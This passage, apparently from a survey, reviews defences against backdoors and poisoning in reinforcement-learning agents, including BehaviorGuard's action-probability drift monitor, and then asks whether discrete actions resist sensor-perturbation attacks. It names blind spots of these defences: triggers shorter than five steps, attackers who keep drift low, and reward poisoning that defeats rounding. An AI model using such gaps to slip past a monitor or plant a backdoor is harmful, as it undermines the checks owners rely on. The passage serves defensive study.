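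Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees that performance falls by less than 50% when up to 7.17% of episodes are poisoned in Freeway and 2.05% in Breakout, compared with 0.008% and 0.0075% for COPA. But their Freeway dataset has 976 episodes, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of an episode. The COPA figures must refer to a larger dataset or use a different unit, so the ratio between the two methods' figures is unreliable. COPA's search also covered only the first 400 of Freeway's 2,000 steps and the first 75 of Breakout's 600.

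### Finding backdoors in a trained agent

Someone who downloads a trained agent can't use these methods, because the poisoning has already happened. Earlier defences such as BIRD and SHINE try to reconstruct the trigger and retrain the agent to ignore it. They look for unusual rewards, so they are weaker against backdoors planted with rewards inside the natural range.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor the agent's action probabilities instead. For each action, they record the average probability μ and standard deviation σ during clean runs. At each later step, they compute

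drift = ½ × sum over actions of ((p − μ)/σ)²

where p is the action's current probability. If an action normally has a probability of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the probability jumps to 0.90, that action alone contributes 128 to the drift. When the drift exceeds its 95th percentile in clean runs for five steps in a row, the defence starts replacing the agent's action half the time. The replacement is the most typical action at that point in a clean episode.

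In the table, a recovery of 1 means the defended agent performs as well as a clean one when the trigger is present. The times include running 1,000 test episodes.

| Defence | Breakout score with trigger | Recovery, ordinary backdoors | Recovery, rewards kept within range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 0 | 0 | 14 minutes |
| BIRD | 404 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 1.3 hours |
| SHINE | 571 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 6.8 hours |
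| BehaviorGuard | 518 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 35 minutes |

The drift formula has one term per action, so it needs a finite set of actions. Yu and colleagues tested an extended version on three competitive games with continuous actions, and in one game it raised the agent's win rate under attack from 18% to 48%. They still list adapting the correction step to continuous actions as future work.

The five-step rule means the defence won't react to a trigger that affects the agent for only four steps, which could be long enough to crash a car. The owner also needs records of clean behaviour, which may be hard to get for a downloaded agent. Yu and colleagues haven't tested the defence against an attacker who deliberately keeps the drift small.

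*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers before the agent is deployed. It uses a tree search in a simulator to look for sequences of opponent moves that most reduce the agent's reward. If the opponent later makes similar moves in a real game, the defence plans a few steps ahead and overrides the agent's action. The method doesn't need the agent's weights or any clean data. It found more than 99% of triggers in a game between simulated humanoids, and raised the agent's win rate from 35% to 53%. However, a search for low rewards would miss a trigger that makes the agent switch to an equally skilled policy.

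Average scores can make a backdoor look easier to remove than it is. *When the World Lies* (2026) studies an agent that plans with a backdoored model of its environment, and measures the cosine similarity between the agent's continuous actions and the attacker's target action. Pruning part of the model and retraining it reduced the average similarity from 0.95 to 0.39, but the agent's success rate with the trigger present also fell, from 10.6% to 7%, and 39% of triggered steps still had a similarity above 0.8. No repair based on retraining brought that share below 27%.

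*TMT* (2026) proposes a more direct repair for robot policies that take images and verbal instructions. A frozen copy of the agent chooses actions from clean images, and a second copy learns to choose the same actions when the trigger is visible. The owner therefore needs examples of the trigger before making the repair.

The type of action made little difference to a defence tested in *TooBadRL* (2025), which describes triggers optimized for maximum influence. Filtering the agent's observations reduced the attack's effectiveness by less than 6%, both in Acrobot, which has discrete actions, and in three tasks with continuous actions.

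### Are discrete actions safer in themselves?

The best evidence that they are comes from an experiment on home batteries. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) trained agents to decide when to charge and discharge a battery. One PPO agent chose from 20 levels, and another PPO agent and an SAC agent chose any value in a continuous range. The attacker made small changes to the trained agents' sensor readings, so this was a test-time attack. The table shows how much each measure rose, on a scale where 1 is its value without a controller.

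| Measure | Discrete PPO | Continuous PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.025 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Daily peaks | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Sudden changes in demand | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.123 |

The discrete agent's electricity use rose about a quarter as much as the continuous PPO agent's, but the advantage nearly disappeared for sudden changes in demand, where SAC did best. The comparison between the two PPO agents doesn't fully isolate the effect of discrete actions, because the continuous one needed a different reward function and 80 times as many training episodes to reach similar electricity use.

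Discrete actions can help here because they work like rounding. A small change in the sensor readings might move a continuous output from 0.31 to 0.34, which would make the battery charge faster. An agent that can choose only multiples of 0.1 would choose 0.3 in both cases. A discrete PPO agent ranks 20 scores instead of rounding one number, but the effect is similar because a small change matters only if it gives a different action the highest score.

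Even when an attack changes the agent's action, the new action may be a neighbouring level that does little harm. In another test, Broda-Milian and colleagues changed about 99% of the discrete agent's actions, yet its electricity use rose only from 0.88 to between 0.91 and 0.93. When they forced the agent towards the most harmful action, its use rose to 3.27, but this took much larger and more obvious changes to the readings. The protection therefore also depends on the actions having an order. In a task where neighbouring actions have unrelated effects, a changed action could be as harmful as any other.

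None of this protects an agent from poisoned rewards. A test-time attacker must push a trained network's output past a fixed boundary, but a reward attacker changes where training puts that boundary. Suppose action A initially scores 0.5 higher than the target action. A small change in the sensor readings may not close this gap, but if the poisoned rewards make the target action better than A, a learner that keeps updating its estimates will eventually rank it above A. Once the victim has learned the target policy, the rounding effect helps the attacker, because small disturbances to the victim's observations are less likely to make it choose a different action.
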